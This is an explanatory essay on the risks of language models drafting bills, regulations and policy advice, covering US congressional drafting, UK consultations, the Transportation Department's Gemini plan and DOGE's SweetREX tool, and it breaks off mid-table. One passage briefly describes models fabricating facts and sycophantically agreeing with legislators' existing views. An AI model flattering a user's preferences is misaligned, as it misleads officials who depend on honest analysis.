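# Risks of language models drafting legislation and advising on public policy

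## How laws, regulations and policy advice are made, and where language models enter

A language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is an AI system that produces text in response to instructions. Legislators, agencies and ministers' offices now use language models to draft bills and regulations, sort public comments on them, and prepare policy advice. Lobbyists and members of the public use them to write to government. Users mostly hope to work faster, and perhaps to make fewer mistakes. One risk is factual error. Another, which is harder to identify, is that a model's output may end up determining a choice that belongs to an elected or appointed official, when nobody has decided that it should. How much these risks matter depends on the process around the model and on who would normally catch a problem.

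### From idea to statute

Members of the US Congress, staff, agencies, the White House, states, interest groups and private citizens all suggest legislation and may help draft it, but only a Member may introduce it, according to *Introducing a House Bill or Resolution* by the Congressional Research Service, Congress's own research staff. A Member who does not want to be closely associated with a bill can add "by request" after the sponsor's name. In most other democracies, a prime minister or another executive official puts proposals before the legislature.

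Members then usually go to legislative counsel, the non-partisan lawyers who turn legislators' policy ideas into legally precise bill text. Each chamber has its own office. The House Office of the Legislative Counsel works in confidence and only for committees and Members. No House rule requires Members to use it for bills, though nearly all do. The lawyers also advise on drafts written by other people, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Legislative Counsel*, so a Member can ask them to check text from a lobbyist or a language model before it is introduced.

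Much of counsel's work is asking questions. The House office's *Introduction to Legislative Drafting*, revised in June 2026, lists what a drafter has to settle: whom the policy covers, who will run it, what happens to people who ignore it, when it starts, and how it fits with existing law. For example, somebody has to decide whether a policy that applies to the states also applies to the territories and the District of Columbia, or whether "Federal funds" includes federal loan guarantees. The sponsor may never have considered either point. A paragraph can read well and still get these points wrong, or misuse a single word in a way that changes its legal effect. In a definition, "means" limits a term to the items listed, while "includes" leaves the list open. When a bill inserts new language into an older statute, "this Act" in that language refers to the older statute, not to the bill.

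Once the House has numbered a bill and sent it to committee, the sponsor can correct even a cosmetic error only through an amendment or by introducing a new bill. Committees receive far more bills than they can pursue, and the chair picks the few that go forward. The committee may hold a hearing. At a later meeting, called the markup, members vote on amendments and then on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* describes what happens next as hard to predict. Most bills that reach the House floor go through a fast procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes, allows no floor amendments and requires a two-thirds vote. In the Senate, ending debate usually takes 60 votes. Both chambers must pass identical text, and the president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it.

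Many people are supposed to read a bill, but they may not read it closely. If a mistake gets through committee, there may be very few chances to fix it afterwards.

### From statute to regulation

Statutes leave many details to agencies, which use the powers a statute gives them to make, change or repeal binding regulations. This process is called rulemaking. In the United States, agencies normally follow the notice-and-comment procedure in the Administrative Procedure Act. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. The proposal begins with a preamble explaining the problem, the data, the agency's reasoning and its legal authority, followed by the regulatory text. The public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and sometimes 180 or more for complicated subjects.

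According to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013), an agency must reason from the record and may not decide by counting supporters and opponents. The record consists of the comments and the scientific data, expert opinion and facts the agency has gathered. One letter with decisive evidence can therefore outweigh thousands of copies of a form letter, and anyone who sorts the comments has to find that letter. The agency may then drop, change or keep the proposal. A major change may call for a second proposal and another round of comments.

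The final rule comes with a preamble in which the agency answers the major criticisms and explains why it rejected the alternatives. "Significant" rules also go to a White House office, the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, once as proposals and again in final form. Its staff examine the costs and benefits and check that the rule fits the president's policy. After publication, people harmed by the rule can usually sue. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*, a court may strike down a rule if it goes beyond the statute, violates a constitutional right, was issued without a required procedure, or is arbitrary or capricious, which roughly means that the agency lacked adequate reasons. Agencies can skip public comment in some cases, such as emergencies and minor technical corrections, but they have to state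 why.

### A consultation in the United Kingdom

A consultation is a government's formal request for public views on a proposal. British departments publish theirs on the GOV.UK website with a closing date. In its *Consultation Principles 2018*, the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government, tells officials to consult while a policy is still taking shape and not to ask about issues they have already settled. They should publish a response within 12 weeks, or explain the delay, and show how the replies informed the policy. According to the government's publishing guidance, *Consultations*, the web page displays the message "We are analysing your feedback" between the closing date and the response. That message is about all that people outside the department can see of this stage, when a model might be used to sort the replies.

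The *Principles* have no legal force, but the courts have adopted four basic requirements for consultation. A public body must consult at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow adequate time, and take the results "conscientiously" into account. A barrister argued for these requirements in a 1985 case against the London borough of Brent, according to the judgment in *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v Eveleigh and others* (2023). The Supreme Court endorsed all four in 2014, according to Monckton Chambers' *Specific proposals impacting rights needed to trigger consultation obligations* (2023).

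Ministers now want to consult less, and in March 2026 the government announced in *Ministers rip up consultation culture* that it would use AI to find consultation and reporting duties that slow down its work. A pilot had found 131 consultation requirements in ten pieces of legislation. A month later the responsible minister, Nick Thomas-Symonds, told Parliament in a written answer, *Public Consultation* (2026), that the policy analysis was still at an early stage. The announcement left open how much the software would also be used to decide which duties are disproportionate, which requires judgment, unlike the clerical work of finding them.

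### Policy briefings and their readers

Most of these steps involve a paper requesting a decision from someone senior. In Britain, a typical one explains why the minister has to choose, gives several options with their risks and benefits, and recommends one, with the evidence in an annex. *Making decisions in government*, a guide for new ministers from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, describes the format. Civil servants call this paper a "submission", but "briefing" is a safer name because "submission" is also the ordinary word for a comment or consultation response sent to a public body.

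Other governments have close equivalents. New Zealand's *Writing for Ministers and Cabinet* (Policy Project, 2025) distinguishes short briefings of about two pages from the aide-memoire, which gives a minister talking points for an event, and from longer policy advice. In a Cabinet paper, the minister addresses colleagues, and officials write in the minister's voice. Advice must be "free and frank", meaning that officials owe the minister their honest professional opinion. An agency may disagree with what the minister wants when it analyses a proposed regulation.

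Other people usually read advice before the minister does. A private office sorts the papers by urgency, and special advisers, who are political appointees, add comments. One former adviser told the Institute for Government that they received 30 to 50 papers a day (*Handling submissions as a special adviser*). David Davis, a former cabinet minister, complained of getting a document of five or ten pages with a two-page summary on top, then a one-page summary, then a handwritten note. George Eustice, another former minister, warned against papers with three options, where two make no sense and the third is the one officials want. Whoever writes the options or the summaries has a good deal of influence over the minister's decision.

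### Where a model can enter

Language models enter lawmaking most visibly in drafting. In 2023 the California congressman Ted Lieu used ChatGPT to generate a resolution about AI, which he called the first federal legislation written by AI. The journalist Katie McQue, in *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?*, also reports less visible uses. Monique Priestley, a state representative in Vermont, puts draft bill language into a model and asks it to revise particular provisions. She also uses models to compare other states' laws, and one such search led her to a California statute on which she based a bill. In that case the model helped her decide what to propose, before the bill had any text.

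Agencies are also building tools to sort public comments, while people use language models to write them. Christopher Cabaldon, a California state senator, says AI-generated comments and requests are already overwhelming small local governments, according to KALW's *New bill would allow local governments to disregard AI-generated submissions* (2026). One model could write a submission and another could summarise it before any official reads it.

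The remaining way language models enter policymaking is through advice. This is probably the hardest to observe, since a minister or an adviser can ask a chatbot in private. In October 2026, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, publicly cited Gemini in support of letting the heads of investigative agencies attend Cabinet meetings, and opposition politicians objected that AI answers should not guide government decisions. NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to...* (2026) recounts the dispute.

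### How a model turns a prompt into text

The user supplies a prompt, which contains the instructions and documents for the task. Software splits it into units, which are words or pieces of words. The model then calculates how likely each possible next unit is, using patterns from its training on a very large amount of human writing. It selects one, partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Further training makes the output follow instructions, and many products also search for relevant documents and add them to the prompt. But the basic step doesn't check whether the text is true, so a wrong section number can read as plausibly as the right one.

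Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, concludes in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) that how true a text sounds is only loosely related to how accurate it is. Because chance plays a part in the output, the same question can also get different answers on different days, and Ascher suggests asking more than once to expose the uncertainty. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told McQue that these systems only make sense of language and predict a sensible next word. This roughly describes the mechanism but understates what the models can do. Ascher, who is not an enthusiast, finds that they are often excellent at explaining and combining legal and technical ideas that their training data cover well. They do worse on specific facts unless someone supplies the relevant documents.

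Fabrication, often called hallucination, is false content that a model presents as fact, such as an invented citation. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the view its user appears to hold. Legislators are unusually exposed to it because, as Priestley points out, they are often looking for support for something they already want to pass. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine failed to flag. Polished, confident prose probably encourages it.

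### The human baseline

Language models should be compared with the existing process, which is not always careful or neutral. Staff write much of the text that legislators introduce, and lawmakers sometimes adopt a lobbyist's draft whole or with few changes, as legal experts told NPR. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, says that 20-year-old interns write a lot of legislation and that AI might improve on some of them. He adds that senior staff, and then the members, vet those first drafts. Contractors used to analyze public comments by photocopying them, cutting them up and sorting the pieces into categories, Coglianese recalled at a panel that Government Executive covered in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*.

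Advice written by people has its own weaknesses. Civil Service World's *Submissions of authority* criticises the usual ministerial paper, a handful of options with risks attached, as guesswork about situations with hundreds of possible outcomes. Dzimwasha and Hodgkin, in *Clearing the consultation sludge is welcome*, argue that consultations and impact assessments too often become exercises in compliance. The government consulted on the health reforms of Andrew Lansley, then health secretary, heard numerous concerns, and went ahead with what the two writers call a disastrous policy. Coglianese thinks AI could reduce mistakes and prejudice in lawmaking.

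On error and bias, then, the gap between language models and the people who already draft and advise is smaller than critics tend to allow. The comparison is harder on responsibility. A supervisor can ask an intern why a clause is there, and a legislator can usually work out what a lobbyist wants. Ascher likens models to junior employees, whose mistakes managers have always had to catch, and accepts that none of the risks is entirely new. But a model has no professional accountability, and it can produce more text than a team has time to evaluate. Ascher proposes limiting an agency's use of the tool to what its reviewers can check, which would lose much of the time saved.

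Maggy Krell, a member of the California Assembly, ran into a related difficulty in December 2026 with a proposed amendment to the state constitution. It would bar AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking and invalidate any law in which that had happened, though legislators could still use AI for research and analysis. Krell did not explain to NPR how anyone would establish that AI had replaced human decision-making, and Calo warned that such a ban must specify precisely what it forbids and to whom it applies. If one legislator accepts a model's definition of "small business" because it looks right, and another chooses the same definition after weighing several, only the first has arguably handed over a decision, yet their bills could match word for word. Assessing any use of these tools requires finding out which decisions move from accountable people to a model, and whether anyone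 can detect the shift.

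## Drafting bills

An aide who wants a bill can type the policy idea into a chatbot and get back several pages of numbered sections, with a short title and definitions, in about a minute. A lobbyist or campaign group can do the same and pass the result to a sympathetic legislator's office. More careful users paste in the statute they want to change, or a similar law from another state, revise the draft clause by clause, and then usually send it to legislative counsel.

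Drafting with language models has become ordinary office work in Congress. Both chambers let staff use chatbots for official business, and the House bought 6,000 licences for Microsoft's Copilot in 2025, according to The Washington Post's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026). One Republican aide uses Copilot to write amendments to spending bills. House guidance bars staff from using AI to finalise legislation, but most of the staff who spoke to the newspaper did not know the rules, and nobody could name a case of either chamber punishing someone for breaking them. The practice drew attention in June 2026, when the office of Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, filed a summary of an amendment to the annual defence bill with a timestamp and the words "Claude responded" pasted in by mistake. Luna replied that most staff use such tools and that AI had not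 written the amendment itself.

### What a sound bill needs

Many bills change existing law through amending instructions, which specify the words to strike or insert and exactly where. If the user has not supplied the current statute, the model may work from an older version in its training data and draft a bill that strikes words no longer in the law. A bill also has to settle the points that counsel normally asks about, such as definitions and start dates, and refer to the right sections of other laws.

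In an invented example, section 12 of a Home Heating Act gives a winter grant to a household if "(1) its income is below $30,000; and (2) it includes a person aged 65 or over." A legislator wants to add households with a disabled member, and the model proposes adding "(3) it includes a person with a disability" at the end. The new paragraph is clear and correctly numbered, but the "and" makes the conditions cumulative, so a household would now probably need a low income, an older member and a disabled member. If 400 households with low enough incomes include an older person and 150 include a disabled person, with 50 counted in both groups, the old law covered 400 households. The legislator meant to raise that to 500, but on this reading the bill would cover only 50.

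A competent drafter would keep the existing list and insert "or a person with a disability" after "65 or over". Even this correct version leaves decisions to make. If another statute offers free insulation to everyone who qualifies under section 12, the amendment enlarges that scheme too, and the legislature has to decide whether to pay for it. If the bill takes effect in January, officials will be taking new applications halfway through the winter. A model can raise these points if the user knows to ask about them.

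House drafters describe errors of this kind. Wade Ballou, who led the House Office of the Legislative Counsel from 2016 to 2024, said AI misses whether a sum of money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. For someone who pays tax at 22%, a $1,000 deduction saves $220, while a $1,000 credit saves $1,000. A person who owes no tax may get nothing from either and would need a grant. Other people who have worked with the office mentioned definitions of "state" that leave out Washington DC and tribal nations, and incorrect references to existing statutes. Ari Hershowitz, a lawyer and technologist, compared the incorrect references to putting thousands of bugs into the legal system. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* recounts these complaints, which Owen Dahlkamp gathered for Politico in August 2026.

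Counsel used to settle questions about a bill's policy before anyone wrote the text. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* describes how Ward Hussey, the House's main tax drafter for much of the postwar period, worked. Members first discussed a tax proposal as a concept. Hussey then questioned the staff about their choices, the consequences and the alternatives, and he and a colleague wrote statutory language only after that. With a chatbot, the text comes first and already looks finished. But Congress had begun to put the text first long before chatbots. In the mid-1990s the House tax committee started requiring bill language before its markups, and outside groups came to supply more of the proposals.

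### The strain on the House drafting office

An anonymous person who has advised the office on AI told Politico that its lawyers spend more time fixing AI-drafted legislation than they would need to write it from scratch. Nobody has published timings to check this estimate, but it fits the testimony that Warren Burke, who now heads the office, gave Congress in March 2026. Burke wrote that "we are bracing for AI to expand our workload" and that text from outside, whether a human or a computer wrote it, often takes significantly longer to review and revise. A lobbyist's draft can therefore cause the same trouble, but language models let far more people produce drafts. A House official, Clocker (2024), had predicted in testimony two years earlier that widespread use of language models would add to the chamber's work.

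The office was already busy. Burke (2025), in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, reported that it prepared 30,494 bills in the 118th Congress, which sat in 2023 and 2024, while Members introduced 10,564. So about two-thirds of the drafts were either dropped or worked into a later version. The office also prepared 21,484 amendments, 46% more than in the 114th Congress eight years earlier.

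It has hired quickly in response. The number of attorneys rose from 47 in 2018 to 78 in the first session of the current Congress, but 58% of them now have less than ten years' service, up from 40% in 2018. Burke says this has created a "training bottleneck", because the attorneys who know a field of law best have to draft in it and teach the newcomers at the same time. Inexperienced reviewers are probably also the most likely to let through a clause like the third paragraph in the heating example.

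The often-cited 72% rise in requests for legislation is accurate but covers only the first 60 days of the current Congress, when the office received 5,623 requests, compared with 3,271 in the same period two years earlier. Over the first 13 months, requests rose 5.7%, from 21,979 to 23,239, as The Next Web notes from the March testimony. By these figures, requests after the first 60 days ran about 6% below the same period in the previous Congress. Members seem to have sent in their ideas earlier, and AI can't fully explain that.

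AI can't explain the longer trend either. House Members introduced 6,536 bills in the 114th Congress and 9,709 in the 117th, an increase of 49%, and the 117th was almost over when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. If language models are straining the office, the effect is more likely to appear in the hours each draft takes than in the number of drafts, and the published statistics don't measure hours.

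Burke's 2025 statement also mentions the office's first "formatting only" track, which has had less attention. Clients who already have text can use it to request the correct layout without any legal review. It was a sensible way to save time, because some bills exist only to make a point and will never pass. But a bill can now look exactly like counsel's work when no lawyer in the office has considered what it does. Monique Priestley, the Vermont representative, told McQue that policy staff in her state have a similar worry, that a lobbyist could give AI-written language directly to a committee chair without it going through counsel. She knew of no case of this.

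Politico knew of no bill written wholly by AI that had reached a vote in either chamber. The evidence is about drafts arriving at the office, and no one has traced a defective federal statute to a chatbot. This is only partly reassuring, because Politico's statement doesn't cover bills written partly by AI, and one staffer said that colleagues who use AI tend to keep quiet about it.

### A tool that stops when it is unsure

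The House has its own software, the Comparative Print Suite, which reads a bill's amending instructions, finds where they apply in the United States Code, the official compilation of federal statutes, and displays the law as amended. When it cannot place a change with confidence, it returns an error. A general chatbot given the same faulty instruction may well guess, and the guess will look like any other answer. Hershowitz told Politico that the House tool produces no hallucinations.

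The comparison slightly favors the tool, because its job is much narrower. It works from one source and answers a definite question, whereas a chatbot has to write new text for a policy that the user has half described. The tool would have accepted the heating amendment, since "add paragraph (3) at the end" is a valid instruction. But it would have printed the new list, and a careful reader would have had a fair chance of noticing the "and". Its main benefit is that it shows the legal effect to a person who can judge it, and it could do this as easily for a model's draft as for a human's.

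Charlotte Lee, who helped design the Comparative Print Suite, told Politico that Members and interest groups can write with AI while counsel cannot use commercial products, which she called "a complete incongruency". That may be changing. Burke testified in March that a group of staff is evaluating Copilot, mainly for tasks such as legal research.

### Bills from models elsewhere

The clearest case of a model's text becoming law comes from Porto Alegre, Brazil. In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor, asked ChatGPT for an ordinance to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. He submitted the result unchanged and did not tell his colleagues where it came from. They passed it unanimously, and he revealed its origin only after it had taken effect, the Associated Press reported that November. The ordinance was short and popular, so the case offers little evidence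 of how a model would handle a tax code. But it shows that a legislature can enact a model's work without knowing it, which makes Politico's finding about Congress less reassuring.

Alexander Kolodin, a Republican state representative in Arizona, used ChatGPT more selectively. He was struggling with the technical definition of a deepfake for a bill about faked recordings of candidates, so he had ChatGPT write it, and he wrote other parts of the bill himself. The governor signed the bill in May 2024. In New York, the Assembly member Clyde Vanel had an AI tool draft a bill on tenants' rights in 2023. Kolodin's approach seems easier to defend, because he knew what he wanted the definition to do and could check whether it did that.

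A survey by the National Conference of State Legislatures found that 44% of state legislative staff used AI at work in 2025, up from 20% a year earlier, according to The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is creeping into American lawmaking* (2026). The figure covers all uses, not just drafting. Kent Roe, a part-time legislator in South Dakota, runs first drafts of bills through Grok, xAI's model. He asks it whether other states have similar laws and gives the draft what he calls a "constitutional stress test". He sometimes runs a prompt ten or even a hundred times to see which answer holds up. Ascher also recommends repetition, but it won't help if the model has learned something false and gives the same wrong answer every time.

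Some groups have built drafting tools for a single purpose. In January 2026 the Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, published a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts that it had prepared with a tool nicknamed the "Byrd Bot". The Senate can pass some budget bills with a simple majority, but under its Byrd Rule the provisions in those bills must affect the budget. The tool searches documents and generates text meant to comply with the rule, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026). A summary of the plan says the tool will also help "preempt Democrat challenges". This is a fairly promising use, because the rule is written down and the Senate's adviser, the parliamentarian, checks compliance independently.

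FiscalNote, a company that sells policy information, markets a platform called PolicyNote that tracks bills, helps draft legislation and forecasts whether it will pass. McQue reports that the company did not disclose which public bodies use PolicyNote, though it claims clients in all three branches of the federal government. Without knowing who uses it, outsiders cannot compare its drafts with the bills legislators introduce.

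Models also help people read legislation that others have drafted. In 2024, France's public finance directorate presented a model that writes neutral summaries of parliamentary amendments. Thousands of amendments arrive during a budget debate, and officials have to explain them to ministers at short notice. A bad summary can change how somebody votes on an amendment.

### The United Arab Emirates' plan

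The most ambitious official project is in the United Arab Emirates, where the Cabinet approved an AI system in April 2025 to draft new laws, review old ones and track their effects. The Cabinet said the system would speed up lawmaking by as much as 70%. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the ruler of Dubai and the country's vice president, said it would "change how we create laws". The Decoder's *UAE bets big on AI to literally rewrite the rules* described the country as wanting AI "in the driver's seat".

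In January 2026 the Cabinet's secretariat published a more detailed and more cautious plan, a white paper written with Presight, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and the consultancy PwC, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE unveils regulatory intelligence ecosystem whitepaper*. The white paper proposes a live digital copy of the country's legislation, regulations and case law. Policymakers could ask how a new law would interact with existing ones, and the system would look for gaps and conflicts and draft text for people to review. Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and 'dynamic' regulatory regime* notes that one principle puts coherence and clarity ahead of "faster law". That principle is in some tension with the 70% target.

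As of November 2026 the system was still in development. Maryam Al Hammadi, the Cabinet's secretary general, said in a speech that the government hoped to release it in 2027 to federal and local bodies, legislators and legal specialists, and that specialists would review its drafts. Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026) describes the 70% cut as still an aim. The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026) reports that a federal decree-law in December required human review of AI-generated decisions and recommendations and barred AI systems from taking over the powers of government authorities. There are no results to judge yet. A legislature with open committee stages would probably struggle to achieve a 70% cut with drafting software, because hearings, negotiation and votes take up so much of the time.

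### What tests have found

In the largest official test in Congress, the Congressional Research Service had six language models produce 3,000 bill summaries over two years, and fewer than 3% met its standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to Legis1. The Service's director, Karen Donfried, gave the result to a House committee in June 2026. Summarising is easier than drafting in some ways, since the text already exists, but both require working out what a string of amending instructions does to the law.

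The figure may not reflect how well the best current models perform, because it pools six models over a period in which the technology improved a great deal. It also counts only the summaries that met the Service's standards, and does not show how many of the rest needed only a small correction. A summary that an analyst can correct in five minutes still saves time. Even so, Donfried told the committee that AI could help identify which bills are heading for a vote, so that analysts do those first, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing on the Congressional Research Service*. The Service plans to spend 12 months comparing five products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot. Donfried is also asking for a recurring $1.6 million for better models and five specialist staff, FedScoop reports.

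Tests of statutory reasoning gave similar results for slightly older models. *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) tested models on unemployment insurance law. Lawyers at the US Department of Labor compile the differences between state laws in this field every year, and the researchers used their work as an answer key. The models were helpful for preliminary research but not accurate enough to do the whole job. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) finds that models can produce impressive private legal documents, but calls commercial models "currently limited" at drafting law. Much of its discussion concerns GPT-4, a model from 2023.

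Models have done better at finding loopholes. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025), Andrew Blair-Stanek, Nils Holzenberger and Benjamin Van Durme asked models to check known strategies for reducing US tax, fill in missing steps, and devise complete strategies of their own. One of the resulting strategies was entirely new. Before a bill passes, a drafting office could ask a model how a well-advised company would avoid each clause. The company's advisers can do the same, and can continue for years after enactment. This is a fairly strong reason for legislatures to search for loopholes first, and false alarms would only take them some time to read.

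Better models will probably make fewer wrong citations and botched instructions, and some of that improvement must have happened since these tests. The problem in Ballou's example is harder to fix this way. Whether a benefit should be a credit or a grant depends on whom the sponsor wants to help. If the prompt leaves that out, even a very capable model can only ask the user or pick one.

### The case for using them

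One argument for using language models to draft bills is that legislators have little help. Noveck (2025) told a House committee that congressional committee staffs are about 40% smaller than in 1980, and that expertise at Congress's research, audit and budget agencies has shrunk by 45% since the mid-1970s. States often have far less help. South Dakota's entire legislature has roughly 60 staff, and Amber Hulse, a state senator there, uses AI for policy research, speeches and writing legislation. Nick Hoheisel, a Kansas representative, says research that took him hours now takes minutes, but he finds that models make things up most when he asks about case law.

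Legislators without staff have usually been able to get finished bills from lobbyists. In 2019 an investigation by USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity found that over eight years state legislators had introduced more than 10,000 bills copied almost entirely from model legislation written by interest groups. More than 2,100 became law. Objections to machine-written bills should be weighed against this practice, because a legislator who can get a workable first draft from AI in a minute depends less on drafts from interest groups. The Economist reports that Priestley also uses AI to check lobbyists' statements while they testify, and that she has caught some of them lying.

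Lobbyists have the same tools and more time to use them. A group that once offered one model bill could now offer fifty, each fitted to a different state's code and harder to recognise as a copy. Specialist lawyers have often worked on a lobbyist's draft, so it may be technically sound even if it is slanted, while a chatbot's draft may fail to work even without any deliberate slant. Law professor Ryan Calo told McQue that models learn from existing laws, so even when their drafts work, legislators who rely on them may repeat past practice that they meant to depart from.

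Checking drafts is probably the safest use of a language model. A model can search a long bill for terms defined twice, references to sections that don't exist, and conflicting dates, and a person can quickly confirm each error. In the heating example, an aide could have asked a model which households would gain or lose the grant under the new wording. Cary Coglianese, a law professor, suggests having trained people and models look for errors in the same draft legislation and comparing the results. Legislative counsel could easily run that test, since the office has thousands of old drafts with its lawyers' corrections.

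TaxProf Blog is more hopeful and suggests using the model in the conversation before drafting. An aide could have it ask the sort of questions Hussey asked, such as who qualifies, what happens to people just outside the limit, and which other laws change, and then take the answers to counsel. The aide would have to learn the subject to answer them, which staff reportedly do less when a chatbot writes the bill, according to Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol*. This would take longer than asking for a finished bill, but counsel would receive a list of decisions the office had actually made instead of having to guess them from several pages of confidently worded text.

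## Writing and repealing regulations

Unlike a legislature passing a bill, a US agency has to publish its reasons for a regulation, so a language model that drafts the regulation also drafts the official justification. The agency usually has to publish its reasons again to repeal a regulation, because repeal generally requires writing a new one. The whole process typically takes a year, according to Government Executive's *Artificial intelligence could supercharge Trump’s deregulatory push, but experts flag shortfalls*.

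Two programmes under the Trump administration were meant to speed up the writing and repeal of regulations. The Department of Transportation planned to write rules with Google's Gemini. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group associated with Elon Musk, offered the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) a tool for repealing rules.

### The Transportation Department and Gemini

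In December 2025 more than 100 Transportation Department employees, including senior lawyers and rule writers, watched a demonstration of Gemini. One attendee told ProPublica, which revealed the plan in January 2026, that the presenter said Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. Someone in the audience suggested a topic, the presenter typed in keywords, and Gemini produced a document resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking. One employee recalled that the document seemed to lack the regulatory text, the part that goes into the Code of Federal Regulations and binds people.

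A preamble without the text of the rule is missing something important. Suppose the department wants truck drivers to take a break after eight hours. The preamble can discuss fatigue for pages without settling whether this means eight hours of driving or eight hours on duty. A driver who spends two hours loading and then seven hours driving would have to stop under an on-duty limit but not under a driving limit. It isn't clear what the presenter's figure of 80% to 90% measured, but if it referred to the number of words, most of the decisions could still be in the remainder.

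The presenter reportedly called most of the text in the department's preambles "word salad". Some preambles probably deserve that description, but agencies also use them to explain why they chose one version of a rule over another.

At a meeting in January, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, set a target of 30 days to turn an idea into a complete draft ready for White House review. Zerzan said it shouldn't take more than 20 minutes to get a draft rule out of Gemini. According to the meeting notes, he also said "We want good enough" and "We're flooding the zone." A model could plausibly produce the text in 20 minutes. Staff would then have the rest of the month to check the law, estimate the costs and find the mistakes. That might be enough time for correcting an outdated form, but probably not for a new standard on gas pipelines.

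Staff told ProPublica that writing rules requires knowledge of the subject and of existing statutes, regulations and case law, and that mistakes could injure or kill people. One employee took the presenter to mean that rule writers would become proofreaders. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, who left before the plan existed, compared it to having a high school intern write the rules. Most of the other critics were anonymous, and the department did not respond to ProPublica's request for comment.

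The department had also lost almost 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since the start of Trump's second term, including more than 100 attorneys. A shortage of lawyers is a good reason to want help with drafting, but it leaves fewer people to catch a model's errors.

### Since the plan became public

One staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft a Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule, which was still unpublished in January. No public report since then appears to identify the rule or describe how the wider plan has worked out. The FAA published at least six proposals between July and mid-September 2026, on subjects from emergency medical kits to firefighting aircraft. The dates, titles and comment deadlines in its list, *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents*, don't show whether a model drafted any of them.

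Zerzan had called the department "the first agency that is fully enabled to use AI to draft rules". Three months earlier, the U.S. Department of Transportation's own *DOT AI Strategy Part III Compliance Plan* (2025) had acknowledged that the department lacked some of the technical capabilities it needed to use AI at scale. Two technology officials in the administration also doubted Zerzan's description, and one thought it was mostly marketing.

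In April 2026 the U.S. Department of Transportation issued a regulation on how it makes regulations, *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026). In it, the department argues that better rules are worth any small delay the procedures cause, which is hard to reconcile with "good enough". Rules that cost the economy $100 million or more a year now need an extra public notice, either before or after the proposal. The department can choose the later notice, but an early one, with its own comment period, could hardly fit into Zerzan's 30 days.

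The Environmental Protection Agency has also announced more than it has done. National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026) reviewed the agency's 82 listed AI uses and found that many were routine, such as scheduling and comparing documents. The Transportation Department's plan may have moved just as slowly, but the department's silence doesn't show whether it has.

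### How SweetREX works

DOGE's tool for repealing regulations is called SweetREX. Wired's *A DOGE AI Tool Called SweetREX Is Coming to Slash US Government* reports that it is named after its developer, a student on leave from the University of Chicago. Slides about the tool advertise an "AI solution for regulation extermination". The advocacy group Democracy Forward obtained the slides through freedom of information requests, and the news site The Lever first reported on them in Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026). The slides and the accompanying reviewer guide, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, describe the process in unusual detail.

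The software takes one section of a regulation, follows its citations to the statutes that authorise it, and downloads their text from the House's online copy of the United States Code. The model receives the section and the statutes with a prompt of more than 8,000 words, and checks the section against nine criteria.

The results go into a spreadsheet with a row for each section. The model enters "yes" or "no" for whether a statute requires the section, explains why, and recommends deleting all of it, part of it or none. Policy staff then choose "agree", "disagree" or "exclude" and add comments, and lawyers review the answers.

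In one sample in the guide, the tool has marked for deletion a clause in federal sugar regulations that fines processors three times the market value of any sugar they knowingly sell above their allocation. Deleting the clause may change very little if the statute already imposes the same fine, but otherwise it could remove the main penalty for breaking the rule. A reviewer would have to read the statute to find out.

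Once staff have finished, they upload the spreadsheet and the software produces a marked-up copy of the regulation. It also drafts the change both as a proposed rule for public comment and as a direct final rule, a faster procedure for changes that nobody is likely to oppose. DOGE supplied both drafts because the second took hardly any extra effort, and it expected attorneys to edit them.

After the comment period, the software groups the comments by argument, and the legal team selects the arguments it wants in the final rule. The team receives a draft by email a few minutes later. It must choose carefully, because an agency has to answer the significant criticisms, including those it would rather omit.

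### Legal questions and policy questions

DOGE derived the nine criteria from Executive Order 14219 and *Loper Bright*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision. The court held that judges must decide for themselves whether an agency has stayed within its statutory authority, and may not defer to the agency just because a statute is ambiguous. The criteria involve quite different kinds of question.

| Criteria | What the model looks for | Kind of question |
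|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | No clear basis in the statute; constitutional problems; unlawful delegation of Congress's power; major issues decided without clear authority | Legal |
| 5–7 | Costs that appear to outweigh benefits; harm to innovation or economic development; undue burdens on business | Policy |
| 8 | Text that only repeats the statute | Mainly drafting |
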